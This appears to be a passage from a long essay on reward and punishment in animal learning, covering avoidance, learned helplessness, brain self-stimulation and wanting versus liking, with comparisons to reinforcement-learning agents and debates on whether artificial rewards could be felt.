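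One difficulty is that the dogs should have stopped jumping once the shock was turned off. The signal no longer predicted a shock, so the fear should have faded and jumping should have brought no relief. Solomon and Wynne replied that a well-trained dog jumps too quickly for fear to develop, so it has little opportunity to unlearn the fear. But if the dog isn't afraid when it jumps, relief from fear can't be what reinforces the jump. Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, describe dogs that, after about 50 trials, stood nonchalantly in front of the barrier and leapt gracefully over it when the signal came. In 1963 Leon Kamin and two colleagues measured rats' fear of a warning signal and found less fear after 27 successful avoidances in a row than after 9.

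Murray Sidman removed the warning signal in 1953. His rats received brief shocks at regular intervals, and each lever press postponed the next shock. They learned to press steadily. A defender of Mowrer can argue that time acts as the signal. If a press always gives the rat 20 seconds of safety, the rat can become more afraid as the 20 seconds run out, and pressing again relieves that fear.

In 1966, Richard Herrnstein and Philip Hineline tested whether rats would learn to avoid shocks without a signal to fear, by making the shocks irregular. For example, a rat might have a 30% chance of a shock every two seconds. Pressing the lever lowered the chance to 10% until the next shock came, and then it returned to 30%. A shock could come immediately after a press, so no interval was safe. Nearly all the rats learned to press, and Herrnstein and Hineline concluded that reducing the rate of shock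 is enough to reinforce an act, without any fear of a signal. Supporters of two-factor theory replied that the feel of pressing the lever could become a signal of relative safety.

Some acts are much easier to teach this way than others. Solomon notes that dogs jumped a barrier reliably after 5 to 15 trials but needed 200 to 600 to learn to lift a paw. He thought the act had to be deliberate, because the shock itself makes a dog pull back its paw by reflex. Each species also has its own innate defensive reactions, which make some acts easier to learn.

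### Is punishment a kind of avoidance?

Mowrer thought punishment and avoidance were the same process. In avoidance, the animal fears an outside signal and acts to end it. In punishment, it fears the sensations that accompany the act, such as the sight and touch of the lever, and reduces its fear by doing something else. On this view, punishment strengthens behaviour that competes with the old habit rather than weakening the habit itself.

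Estes doubted that punishment stops an act by strengthening a competing avoidance response, since strong shocks suppress an act quickly and reliably but often fail to teach avoidance. Dunham (1971) found no direct evidence for the competing behaviour. Experimenters usually inferred that it had become stronger because the punished act had stopped, but that was what they were trying to explain.

By 1967 Estes had come to think that reward and punishment are symmetrical, though not in the way Thorndike first supposed. In his revised theory, hunger and pain each have a system that energises related behaviour, and activity in the pain system inhibits the hunger system. A signal for shock should therefore suppress pressing for food but strengthen pressing to avoid shock, and Estes cites experiments that found both effects.

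Punishing an act that an animal performs out of fear can even strengthen the act. J. Merrill Carlsmith trained some rats to run to avoid a shock and others to run to avoid a loud horn, then punished running with either the shock or the horn. Rats punished with the event they had learned to avoid kept running longer than rats punished with the other one.

### Better than expected

Temporal-difference learning offers an answer to the avoidance puzzle, because it compares what happens with what the learner expected. *Frustration due to reward prediction error* notes that an expected reward can be negative. Suppose a shock is worth −10 and the effort of jumping −1. After a few shocks, the dog expects −10 when the signal comes on. The first time it jumps and nothing further happens, the error is

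δ = −1 − (−10) = +9

This is a large positive error, although the dog has received nothing good, and it strengthens jumping in the same way that food would. Here is what happens next if the learner corrects the value of the signal by half of each error:

| Jump | Value of the signal before the jump | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | +9 |
| 2 | −5.5 | +4.5 |
| 3 | −3.25 | +2.25 |
| 4 | −2.13 | +1.13 |
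| After many jumps | −1 | 0 |

If we treat the signal's negative value as fear, the fear fades as the dog becomes good at jumping. The dog still has a reason to jump, because it has also learned that staying is worth −10 and jumping is worth −1. Turning off the shock doesn't change these values, because the dog never stays long enough to find out. If the experimenter blocks the way, the dog has to stay. At the same learning rate, four trials without a shock raise the value of staying from −10 to −5, −2.5, −1.25 and then −0.63, which is better than the −1 for jumping. In 1953, Solomon, Kamin and Wynne blocked the way with a glass barrier, which made some of their dogs, but not all, stop jumping.

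The same calculation applies to Herrnstein and Hineline's rats. If a shock is worth −10, a 30% chance of one is worth −3 and a 10% chance is worth −1. A press therefore raises the expected value from −3 to −1, even though a shock sometimes follows it.

Pain relief also seems to involve some of the same brain systems as reward. Edita Navratilova and colleagues reported in 2012 that relieving rats' pain after surgery increased dopamine release, and that the rats came to prefer the place where they had received relief.

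### Shock without control

In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (1967), Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, two graduate students in Solomon's laboratory, investigated why some dogs failed to learn to escape. They gave two groups of dogs 64 shocks each in a hammock. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Dogs in the second got shocks of the same length on average, but pressing the panel did nothing. A third group got no shocks. The next day all the dogs had ten trials in a shuttle box, where they could end a shock by jumping the barrier.

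| What happened in the hammock | Average failures to escape in ten trials | Dogs that failed at least nine times |
|---|---|---|
| Shock that the dog could stop | 2.6 | 0 of 8 |
| Shock that the dog could not stop | 7.3 | 6 of 8 |
| No shock | 2.3 | 1 of 8 |

Shock alone could not explain the failures, because dogs that had been able to stop the shocks learned normally afterwards. Learning to escape first also gave dogs lasting protection. Dogs that had learned to escape in the shuttle box before receiving uncontrollable shocks in the hammock still escaped when they returned to the box.

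Seligman and Maier called the failure learned helplessness, and later defined control in terms of two probabilities. An animal controls an outcome if the outcome is more or less likely when the animal performs some act than when it doesn't. If a shock has a 20% chance of ending whether or not the dog presses the panel, pressing gives the dog no control. They argued that the dogs had learned that nothing they did affected the shock, and that this discouraged them from trying in the shuttle box. It also made the dogs slow to learn from success, since a helpless dog that happened to jump the barrier often went back to accepting the shock.

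Of about 150 dogs given uncontrollable shocks between 1965 and 1969, around two-thirds later failed to learn to escape shocks, compared with about 5% of dogs that hadn't had uncontrollable shocks. Rats at first seemed hardly affected. Experimenters found clear helplessness in rats only when escape was harder, such as when they had to press a lever three times to end the shock.

The original theory didn't easily explain why the effect was often brief. Dogs that waited 48 hours between the hammock and the shuttle box escaped normally, but a belief that nothing works shouldn't disappear in two days. In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, Maier and Seligman (2016) reversed their explanation, arguing that passivity is an unlearned reaction to prolonged shock and that animals can learn that they have control.

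Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, describe experiments in which some rats can stop shocks to their tails by turning a wheel. Uncontrollable shocks strongly activate serotonin-releasing cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small area of the brainstem. The cells then stay oversensitive for a few days, which would explain why the effect is brief. When a rat has control, part of its prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, inhibits those cells.

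Experimenters tested this by directly changing activity in the prefrontal cortex. When they silenced it during controllable shocks, the rats still learned to turn the wheel but later behaved as if the shocks had been uncontrollable. When they activated it during uncontrollable shocks, the rats later escaped normally. These results are the best evidence for the new theory because they separate the rat's control over the shock from the brain's response to that control.

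Nearly all of this work used male rats. Female rats learn to turn the wheel just as well, but having control over the shocks doesn't protect them. They seem to learn the response as a habit, without using the prefrontal system. Blocking one type of dopamine receptor in their prefrontal cortex made control protective. Two animals can therefore learn the same escape response from the same shocks but be affected differently later.

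### Monkeys that press for shock

In the late 1960s Roger Kelleher and William Morse found that squirrel monkeys would keep pressing a lever when the only result was an electric shock. In one experiment, the first press after ten minutes produced a shock. The monkeys pressed faster as the ten minutes passed, as animals do when the reward is food. In the eleventh minute every press produced the same shock, and the monkeys stopped pressing. Whether the shock maintained or suppressed pressing therefore depended on the rule for delivering it.

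In The Transmitter's *This paper changed my life*, the neuroscientist Erin Calipari discusses a related experiment from 1969. The monkeys pressed more when each press made the shock come sooner than when a press produced a shock after a fixed time. Calipari takes this as proof that behaviour doesn't always depend on whether an outcome is good or bad, and she distinguishes an event's value from its effect on behaviour.

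It is less clear that the monkeys wanted the shock. In many of these experiments they had first learned to press to avoid shocks, and a monkey that keeps pressing may not discover that stopping would now be safer. The shocks may also have signaled that the situation was still dangerous, which would explain why pressing faded when the experimenters stopped the shocks. The shock was still a reinforcer by the usual definition, so we cannot tell from an event's effect on one response whether the event is hardwired as good or bad.

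### Moving the zero

Shifting every reward by the same constant changed the best choice in the rat's corridor, where the trial could end early, but it cannot do so in a task that never ends. There, adding c to every reward adds the same amount to the value of every plan:

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

The prediction errors also stay the same once the learner has adjusted to the change. The reward rises by c, the discounted value of the next state by γc/(1 − γ), and the value of the current state by c/(1 − γ). The first two increases add up to the third, so all three cancel in the formula for δ.

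If the task can end, the constant adds more to a long plan than to a short one. Over T steps it adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). Suppose a robot is on a hot floor and gets −1 for every step there, including the step on which it leaves. It can leave in three steps, which ends the task, or stay forever. With γ = 0.9, the two plans compare like this:

| Plan | Original rewards | After adding 2 to each reward |
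|---|---|---|
| Leave in three steps | −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71 | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 |
| Stay forever | −10 | 10 |

The robot originally leaves the hot floor as fast as it can, but it stays once the programmer adds 2 to the reward for each step before the task ends. This is because ending the task is equivalent to getting 0 forever, and the programmer has not added 2 to those zeros. If the robot also gets 2 per step after leaving, then leaving is worth 2.71 + (0.729 × 20) = 17.29 and is again better than staying.

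### Learning pain separately

Ben Seymour argued in *Pain: A Precision Signal for Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) that the main function of pain is to direct behaviour away from harm, both now and in the future, and not just to measure injury. On this view, the brain adjusts pain to make it useful for learning and control, which would explain why the same injury can hurt more or less in different circumstances. Programmers, by contrast, usually treat damage as a negative number added to the same total as all other rewards and penalties.

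In 2017, Stefan Elfwing and Seymour introduced the MaxPain algorithm, which learns about reward and punishment separately. One part estimates the most reward that could follow each action, and the other estimates the most pain, assuming the agent makes the worst possible choices from then on. The agent then weights the two estimates and subtracts the pain from the reward.

Suppose an agent can reach a reward of 10 in four steps along the edge of a cliff, or in six steps by a path one square further back. An ordinary learner values each step as if it will make the best choices afterwards, so once it has learned to avoid falling, the cliff doesn't lower the value of the shorter path. With γ = 0.9, the shorter path is worth 7.29 and the longer one 5.90, so it takes the shorter path. Now suppose that in MaxPain a fall causes 10 units of pain, halved for each step of delay. The first step towards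 the edge then has a pain value of 5, because the agent could fall on the next step, and the first step along the longer path has a pain value of 2.5. If reward and pain are weighted equally, the shorter path scores 7.29 − 5 = 2.29 and the longer one 5.90 − 2.5 = 3.40, so the agent takes the longer path.

Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain in a grid world and on a task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. It behaved more safely, especially early in learning. This is a practical reason for separate systems like those in Estes's theory, but it doesn't show that animals calculate pain in this way. The agent can be too cautious, because it treats a dangerous move as a risk even when it would never make that move.

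*Exploration Through Introspection* (Petrowski and Gašić, 2026) used a signal inspired by pain to make agents explore. The agent lived on a grid of 49 squares and scored a point for every step it spent on the square with food. In the harder version, the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps of the agent's 5,000-step life. The agent's reward could include the food itself, how the food compared with the agent's expectation, and how it compared with a fixed target. The program treated a negative total reward as a sign of harm, used these signs to estimate the probability that the agent was in pain, and subtracted a multiple of that probability from the reward.

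Petrowski and Gašić compared a "normal" pain estimate with a "chronic" one, in which pain tends to persist and the signs of harm are ambiguous. These are the average food scores over 300 runs with the best settings they found for each type of agent:

| What the reward included | No pain | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 1,587 | 3,102 | 4,143 |
| Food and expectation | 2,371 | 3,814 | 4,215 |
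| Comparison with a target only | 4,171 | 4,173 | 4,178 |
| All of them | 4,195 | 4,210 | 4,236 |

The chronic signal contains no information about what is happening to the agent, because its settings give a 60% chance of a sign of harm whether or not the agent is in pain. The signs therefore cannot change the estimated probability of pain, b, which settles where b = 0.8b + 0.7(1 − b), at about 0.78. The agent then loses the same amount at every step. In a life of fixed length, this constant loss doesn't change which behaviour earns the most reward.

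A constant penalty can still help an agent that is learning. Suppose all its estimates start at 0. If it tries an action and gets no reward, the estimate stays at 0 and the action looks as good as any other. If every step carries a penalty of 0.1, the estimate for that action falls below 0 and the untried actions look better, so the agent explores more. This probably explains most of the improvement, because the pain signal added almost nothing when the reward already included a comparison with a fixed target, which also subtracts a constant.

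The chronic agent collected the most food even though its total lifetime reward, which Petrowski and Gašić call its "well-being", was negative. They compare its behaviour to seeking relief, although a negative total doesn't show that the agent feels anything. Nothing on the grid could injure the agent, so the experiment did not test whether the signal would help it avoid harm.

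## Pleasure: brain stimulation, wanting and liking

In 1953 the American psychologist James Olds discovered by accident that a rat would work for an electric current in its own brain. He had just joined Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University in Montreal, where a graduate student, Peter Milner, taught him to implant electrodes. They were aiming for the reticular formation, a midbrain region involved in sleep and waking, but in Olds's first rat the electrode went much too far forward. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, attributes the error to inexperience. An X-ray revealed the misplacement, but the rat died and they could not recover its brain, so they never confirmed exactly where the tip had been.

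Olds put this rat in a large box and switched on the current briefly whenever it went to one corner. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) reprints his account of what followed. The rat kept returning to the corner, and the next day it seemed even keener. Olds first thought the current made it curious. He then drew it to a different corner within five minutes by giving it a pulse for each step in the right direction, much as Skinner shaped pigeons with food. After the rat had gone 24 hours without food, Olds put it on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms. It received the current halfway along the right arm, and it always stopped there instead of going on to the mash.

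Other researchers had stimulated the same parts of the brain for years. Norgren suggests that they missed the effect because they were physiologists interested in other things, whereas Olds had written his doctoral thesis on learning and could recognize a reinforcer.

### Pressing for current

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, let rats deliver the current to themselves by pressing a lever. As NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains, the lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for half an hour. They counted the share of 30-second periods in which the rat pressed at least once. These are some of the results for their 15 rats, as given in revision notes for schools, SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*:

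| Electrode site | Rats | Current on | Current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Caudate nucleus | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The septal area lies near the middle of the brain, just above the hypothalamus. The two rats in the bottom row pressed the lever only when it delivered no current, so the current was probably punishing them. Most sites were tested in only one or two rats, and the measure is a poor indicator of pressing speed, since a rat could score 100% with 120 presses an hour.

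*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports how often rats pressed a pedal to stimulate their own brains. With no current, they stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay where they stood to look out of the box, and about five times an hour after that. With current at a rewarding site, they pressed at least 200 times an hour. Electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus often produced 5,000 presses an hour, and the highest rate, from a site in the midbrain, was 7,000, or nearly two a second. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. In an early survey of 76 electrodes, current was rewarding at 36 sites, and rats avoided it at 11.

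Olds's later essay *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* describes two of his colleagues' initial objections. The current might simply excite the rat, which would then hit a large pedal in a small box whatever it was trying to do. Or each pulse might leave something like an itch that the next pulse relieved. Olds therefore made rats run through a maze for the current, with a day between sessions. On successive days, their first run took over 100 seconds, then about 50, 30 and 12. Excitement alone would not have taught them the route, and after a day without current they had no itch left to relieve.

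In another test, rats could get the next few pulses of brain stimulation only by crossing a grid that shocked their feet. Well-fed rats accepted stronger shocks for the stimulation than hungry rats did for food.

### Starving next to food

Olds also describes rats that could eat for only 45 minutes a day, just long enough to stay healthy. When they could press for current during the same 45 minutes, they almost stopped eating and would have starved if the experimenters had not intervened.

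Rats don't always prefer brain stimulation to food, however. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017) let five hungry rats choose repeatedly between half a second of brain stimulation and one or two sugar pellets. The rats either preferred the sugar or had no preference, depending on the strength of the current and the number of pellets.

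The difference may come from how the choices were arranged. Suppose a pellet is worth 5 and takes ten seconds to eat, while a pulse is worth 1 and takes one second. A rat choosing between one pellet and one pulse should take the pellet. A rat with a free minute can get 60 from pulses but only 30 from pellets. Pulses also don't fill the rat up, so the sixtieth can be worth as much as the first.

*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* describes rats that received current in the same pathway continuously for up to six weeks. They lost some weight at first, then regained it. The paper presents this as refuting the idea that the reward of stimulation outweighs the need to eat. But the rats received the current regardless of what they did, so they never had to choose between stimulation and food.

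### Reward without a falling drive

Hull's followers thought a drive was strong stimulation of the nervous system, and that a reward reduced this stimulation. But Olds's rats worked for electric current to the brain, which added stimulation, even when they were well fed. A defender of the theory could reply that the current happened to reduce some drive. If so, current that makes a full rat eat should be unpleasant, because it would in effect switch hunger on.

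In *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), every rat that ate when current was applied to the lateral hypothalamus also pressed at a high rate to receive the same current. Olds adds that stimulating a nearby area that stops rats eating was aversive, although it might have been expected to feel like pleasant fullness. The 1962 title probably overstates the overlap. *Optogenetic mapping of feeding and self-stimulation within the lateral hypothalamus*, which used light to activate cells more selectively, found no reliable relation between how much the stimulation made a rat eat and how hard the rat worked for it.

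The current seems to act on systems that deal with bodily needs. At some sites rats pressed more when they were hungry, and at others castrated rats pressed more after an injection of testosterone. Sites affected by hunger tended not to be affected by testosterone, and vice versa. So the electrode may imitate a signal that normally means food or a mate has arrived, much as saccharin imitates sugar. This is compatible with the idea that reward evolved to serve the body's needs, but not with Hull's stronger claim that nothing is rewarding unless a drive falls.

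### Was the current pleasant?

Olds thought the brain stimulation was pleasurable. He wrote that his first rat stayed in its corner with "an excited and happy look", and that human patients with similar electrodes gave confused but repeatedly positive reports. But pressing a lever is poor evidence of pleasure, since monkeys have pressed levers for painful shocks. Olds also described work by Warren Roberts in which animals turned a brain current on and then hurried to turn it off.

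Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, measured rats' reactions to tastes by squirting liquid into their mouths through a tube and filming their faces. Sweet liquids make rats lick their lips, and bitter ones make them gape and shake their heads. Monkeys, apes and human babies react in similar ways. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* points out that how much an animal eats or which food it chooses depends partly on its motivation to approach food. Because the animal doesn't have to work for the liquid, its face can show its reaction to the taste alone.

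In the 1980s most researchers, including Berridge, believed that dopamine produced the pleasure of a reward. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes how the facial test changed his mind. He and his colleagues used a toxin to destroy 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But they licked their lips as much as normal rats when sugar water went into their mouths. They could still learn to dislike it if illness followed, and a drug that makes food taste better without acting on dopamine increased their positive reactions.

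Raising dopamine activity made rats pursue and eat more food without making their facial expressions more positive. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used electrodes to stimulate rats' brains in a way that made them eat, but the rats showed no more enjoyment of sugar than before. Olds's rats may therefore have felt a strong urge to press again without getting much pleasure from it. These results don't rule out pleasure from stimulating other sites, since an electrode activates many kinds of cell at once.

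### Wanting, liking and learning

Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson concluded that reward has at least three parts. "Liking" is the immediate positive reaction to a reward. "Wanting" is the pull that a reward, or a signal for it, exerts at a given moment. Learning is acquiring predictions about what leads to what. They put the first two terms in quotation marks because these processes can occur without a conscious feeling. In their view, dopamine is necessary for "wanting" but not for "liking". Opioids in certain small brain areas increase "liking".

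The salt experiment also separates these processes, because the rats wanted salt before they had ever liked it.

Learning is harder to separate from dopamine. *Dopamine in the Brain* describes experiments by Siobhan Robinson and colleagues on mice that could not make dopamine. Such mice normally hardly move, but after a dose of caffeine they ran a T-shaped maze. When the experimenters later restored their dopamine, the mice showed that they had learned where the food was, so dopamine was not necessary for this learning. This result is consistent with the experiments in which artificial dopamine bursts caused learning, because a brain may have more than one way to learn about food.

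Studies of people mostly show the same split between wanting and liking. Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which drugs that reduce dopamine's effects made people want a reward less but not like it less. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and that they were choosing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

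### What a rat's face can show

Lip-licking seems to show that an intact rat is evaluating a taste, though this doesn't settle whether the rat feels anything. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* notes that rats make the same expressions when their forebrains have been disconnected, and so do babies born without most of the brain, which could suggest that lip-licking is only a reflex. But an intact rat's expressions also change with what it has learned and with opioids in its forebrain, and a fixed reflex would not.

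Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist known for his research on fear in rats, doubts that science can settle whether animals have conscious feelings, and relies on what people say about their own. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, replies that we can't be certain about other people's feelings either, so we shouldn't demand certainty only for animals. He also cites an experiment in which thirsty people were shown happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Those shown happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink, although their reported mood didn't change. This supports his view that emotional reactions can be unconscious, but it also weakens the case for pleasure in rats, because a rat's positive expression might not involve a feeling either.

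Rolls (2025) makes a different criticism in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*. He argues that genes specify a goal, such as a sweet taste, and that this single specification explains both why an animal works for the goal and its emotion on getting it. It would be wasteful for evolution to specify the two separately. This is a good reason to expect wanting and liking to go together in a healthy animal, but it doesn't explain away the findings in dopamine-depleted rats, because two processes can serve the same goal and still fail separately.

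Robinson and Berridge report that most specialists now accept that dopamine is not the source of pleasure, although some prominent addiction researchers still write as if it were. Robinson and Berridge are judging the success of their own theory, but other researchers routinely distinguish wanting from liking. For example, *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals* (2026) uses this distinction to argue that a picture of food may not make people want anything unless it predicts that food is coming.

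### Reward as metabolic gain

Cohen and Atzil (2026), in *A metabolic framework for reward*, propose defining reward without pleasure. They argue that dopamine and opioids mainly regulate the body. Dopamine speeds up processes such as breathing, digestion and immune activity, which uses more energy, and opioids slow them down. An animal may feel rising energy use as motivation to act and falling energy use as relief. Behaviour is reinforced when it reduces energy use.

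In one model, a disturbance is measured by adding up its size over time, and the reward for an action is how much it reduces that total. If a bodily process runs 10 units above its resting level for five minutes, the total is 50. If the animal does something that ends the disturbance after two minutes, the total is 20, so the reward is 30.

The proposal explains why dopamine and opioids are active in pain and stress as well as in pleasure, and it defines reward by something a physiologist could measure. But the roles of the two chemicals are less distinct than the theory requires. Cohen and Atzil count yawning and a fall in body temperature as ways dopamine increases bodily activity, which makes the category very broad. They cite evidence that morphine in one part of the brain suppresses feeding, but opioids in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, make rats eat voraciously.

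Cohen and Atzil's account also revives much of Hull's theory, with energy use in place of drives, so Olds's rats are a problem for it as they were for Hull. A well-fed rat that presses a pedal 2,000 times an hour for a day is using energy rather than saving it. Cohen and Atzil could reply that the electric current imitates the brain's signal that energy has been saved. In that case, the signal trains the rat, and metabolic gain explains why the signal evolved.

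### One number for several processes

Even in a rat, a reward signal that trains behaviour need not correspond to pleasure. Anyone comparing animals with artificial learners therefore has to specify which part of animal reward the artificial learner's numerical reward represents.

Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, tentatively suggests that the reward r might correspond to liking, the prediction error δ to learning, and the agent's inclination to act to wanting. But in a simple artificial learner, the inclination to act comes entirely from past rewards. If an action stops earning reward, the learner continues to "want" what it no longer "likes" only until it has updated its estimate of the action's value. By contrast, Robinson and Berridge argue that people with addictions can want a drug intensely for years after they have stopped liking it.

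In 2009 Jun Zhang, Berridge and colleagues proposed a model that separates wanting from liking. They multiplied the learned value of a signal by a factor κ (kappa), which depends on the current state of the body and the dopamine system. A signal with a learned value of 10 therefore has a pull of 10κ. If κ is 0, the animal does nothing to get the reward, although it would still react normally to the reward in its mouth, like the rats without dopamine. If κ is 3, the pull rises to 30, but the reward is no more pleasant. Multiplication cannot explain the salt experiment, because no positive κ turns a negative value into a positive one. For that case they added the natural logarithm of κ to the learned value. With a learned value of −1 and κ = 20, the pull is about −1 + 3 = 2, and the rat approaches a signal it used to avoid.

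Few artificial learners need this extra factor for their tasks. Without it, the same number determines what the agent learns, what it pursues and, if we accept the comparison, what it enjoys.

### Could an artificial reward be felt?

Tomasik argues that even the simple reinforcement learners of 2014 deserved a very small amount of moral concern. He thinks sentience, the capacity for experience, comes in degrees and depends on how many relevant operations a mind performs and how complex they are. Artificial reinforcement learning copies some of these operations in simplified form, including the prediction errors that dopamine seems to carry. Because these operations concern an agent's goals and what counts as good or bad for it, he considers them relevant to its welfare, unlike addition.

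Tomasik holds that sentience comes in degrees, an idea many people would reject. He argues that if sentience appeared all at once during evolution, two completely unconscious animals must have had a conscious child whose brain was almost the same as theirs. He adds that anyone who still thinks sentience is all-or-nothing should give some probability to a learning program having it. This second argument requires very few assumptions, but it justifies very little unless we can say how large that probability is.

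Simple programs can meet many proposed tests for consciousness. Tomasik imagines a robot that monitors light, temperature and energy, and broadcasts whichever reading is furthest from its usual level to the rest of its program. This roughly matches one leading theory, in which information becomes conscious when it is broadcast widely in the brain. Most people would conclude that the test is too easy. Tomasik agrees that a single test can be met trivially and recommends using many, but he still regards the robot as marginally sentient.

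The research on liking creates a more specific difficulty, because brains and programs match most closely in prediction errors, which belong to learning, and learning can happen without reported pleasure. A dose that the cocaine users could not feel still reinforced their choices. Tomasik answers a similar point by suggesting that the parts of our brains that learn unconsciously may have their own experiences that we cannot report, though nobody has a way to test this.

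It is also unclear how a program's rewards would translate into good and bad feelings. In an endless task, adding a constant to every reward can turn punishments into rewards without changing the best behaviour. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 doesn't change the best behaviour either, and it would be strange if this made the agent's suffering a thousand times worse. If such an agent feels anything, its feelings must depend on more than the numerical value of its rewards.

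In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up 14 indicators of consciousness from scientific theories. Only one included learning from feedback in pursuit of goals. The researchers concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators.

In 2024 Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues adapted a test from animal research that measures whether an animal will give up some of a reward to avoid pain. They told language models to score as many points as possible, then said that the highest-scoring option would cause the model pain of a stated intensity. Several models gave up points once the stated pain was severe enough. Hermit crabs that make this trade-off have received real shocks, whereas the models were only given a sentence about pain and had learned from human writing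 how people respond to it.

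## Innate limits on what reward can teach

In 1956 the American psychologist Gregory Kimble wrote that an animal can learn to do almost anything it is capable of, in response to any stimulus it can perceive. A Macmillan textbook quotes him to illustrate what most researchers then believed. On this view, an animal needs only some innate rewards and a general learning rule, and it learns the rest from experience, so researchers could hope to find the laws of learning for every species by studying rats pressing levers and pigeons pecking keys. Over the next fifteen years, several experimenters found animals whose learning didn't fit this view.

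### Taste and sickness, noise and shock

John Garcia came across the problem while studying low doses of radiation. In *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, Domjan (2015) recounts that Garcia's rats drank less than usual in the radiation chamber but not in their home cages. The chamber had plastic water bottles and the cages had glass ones, so the rats might have been avoiding a faint taste of plastic. When Garcia sweetened the water in the chamber with saccharin, they drank far less of it.

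In 1966 Garcia and Robert Koelling let thirsty rats lick a spout that gave them saccharin-flavoured water. Each lick also set off a light and a noise. The experimenters then made some of the rats sick, with X-rays or an injection of lithium, and gave others a shock to the feet. After several sessions they tested the taste and the light-and-noise cue separately.

| Punishment | Sweet water, no light or noise | Plain water with light and noise |
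|---|---|---|
| Sickness | Strong aversion | Little or none |
| Shock | Little or none | Strong aversion |

Whether the rats learned more about the taste or about the lights and noises depended on whether they were punished with sickness or shock. If rats simply noticed tastes more, both groups should have learned more about the taste. Sickness being a worse punishment than shock doesn't explain the result either, because the sick rats should then have learned more about both cues.

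The experiment had no control groups, so the rats might not have connected the cues with the punishments. A recent shock might make rats wary of any new light or noise, and sickness might make them wary of any new taste. Van Miller and Domjan confirmed in 1981 that both kinds of wariness exist, but the wariness of lights and noises was gone five minutes after a shock, and the wariness of tastes was gone six hours after an injection that caused sickness. They then gave each rat a single pairing of one cue with one punishment, followed the next day by the other punishment, so that all the rats had experienced both. Four days later, the rats almost completely avoided a taste that had come before sickness or a light that had come before shock. They showed no sign of having learned to avoid a taste paired with shock or a light paired with sickness.

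Rats associate sickness with tastes more readily than with other cues, but adults might have learned this bias from a lifetime of meals. In 1982 Gemberling and Domjan therefore tested one-day-old pups. The pups' eyes and ears were still closed, so the experimenters used the feel of cardboard instead of light and noise. Sickness made the pups avoid saccharin but not cardboard, and shock made them avoid cardboard but not saccharin. This makes it very unlikely that experience after birth creates the bias. However, Domjan counts fewer than a dozen studies of this full pattern, many of them from his own laboratory.

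### Learning over hours

Garcia also found that rats can learn to avoid a taste when sickness follows it after a long delay. In a second experiment from 1966, he gave rats a sweet drink and injected them with a nauseating drug at various times afterwards. Delays of up to 30 minutes hardly weakened the aversion, and later experiments found learning after several hours, whereas some of Grice's rats had failed to learn with a delay of ten seconds. Rats can also learn from a delayed benefit. Those deprived of thiamine, a vitamin, came to drink more of a sweet solution when an injection of thiamine followed half an hour later.

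A standard artificial learner would have great difficulty with such a delay. With γ = 0.9 and one step per second, a punishment 30 minutes away is weighted by 0.9¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁸³. A designer could raise γ or use longer steps, but the rat seems to need a long memory mainly for tastes. Claire Palmerino and colleagues found in 1980 that rats learned to avoid a smell if sickness followed at once, but not if it came 30 minutes later.

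When the smell was paired with a taste, however, the rats later avoided the smell alone, even if the sickness had begun two hours later. Blocking would predict the opposite, because a strong taste should leave little surprise for the smell to account for. Hawks behave similarly. Those that became ill after eating a black mouse refused both black mice and white mice. If the black mouse had also tasted unusual, they recoiled from the next black one on sight but readily ate white ones.

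Several journals rejected the paper on taste and shock, and two rejected the one on delay. In *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe*, Garcia (1981) recalls that some reviewers thought the first experiment had too many treatments and others thought it had too few. One complained that the researchers didn't know how X-rays worked as a reinforcer. Garcia then repeated the first experiment with the size of food pellets in place of the light and noise, and the second with thiamine in place of the drug. Each time, a journal that had refused the original accepted the new version. Garcia concluded that editors, like rats, distrust anything new until they have tasted it. He wrote as an injured party, and the critics who asked for control groups had a point. Domjan first took Garcia's side, then decided the objection was reasonable and ran the experiments that answered it.

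### Pigs that would not bank their coins

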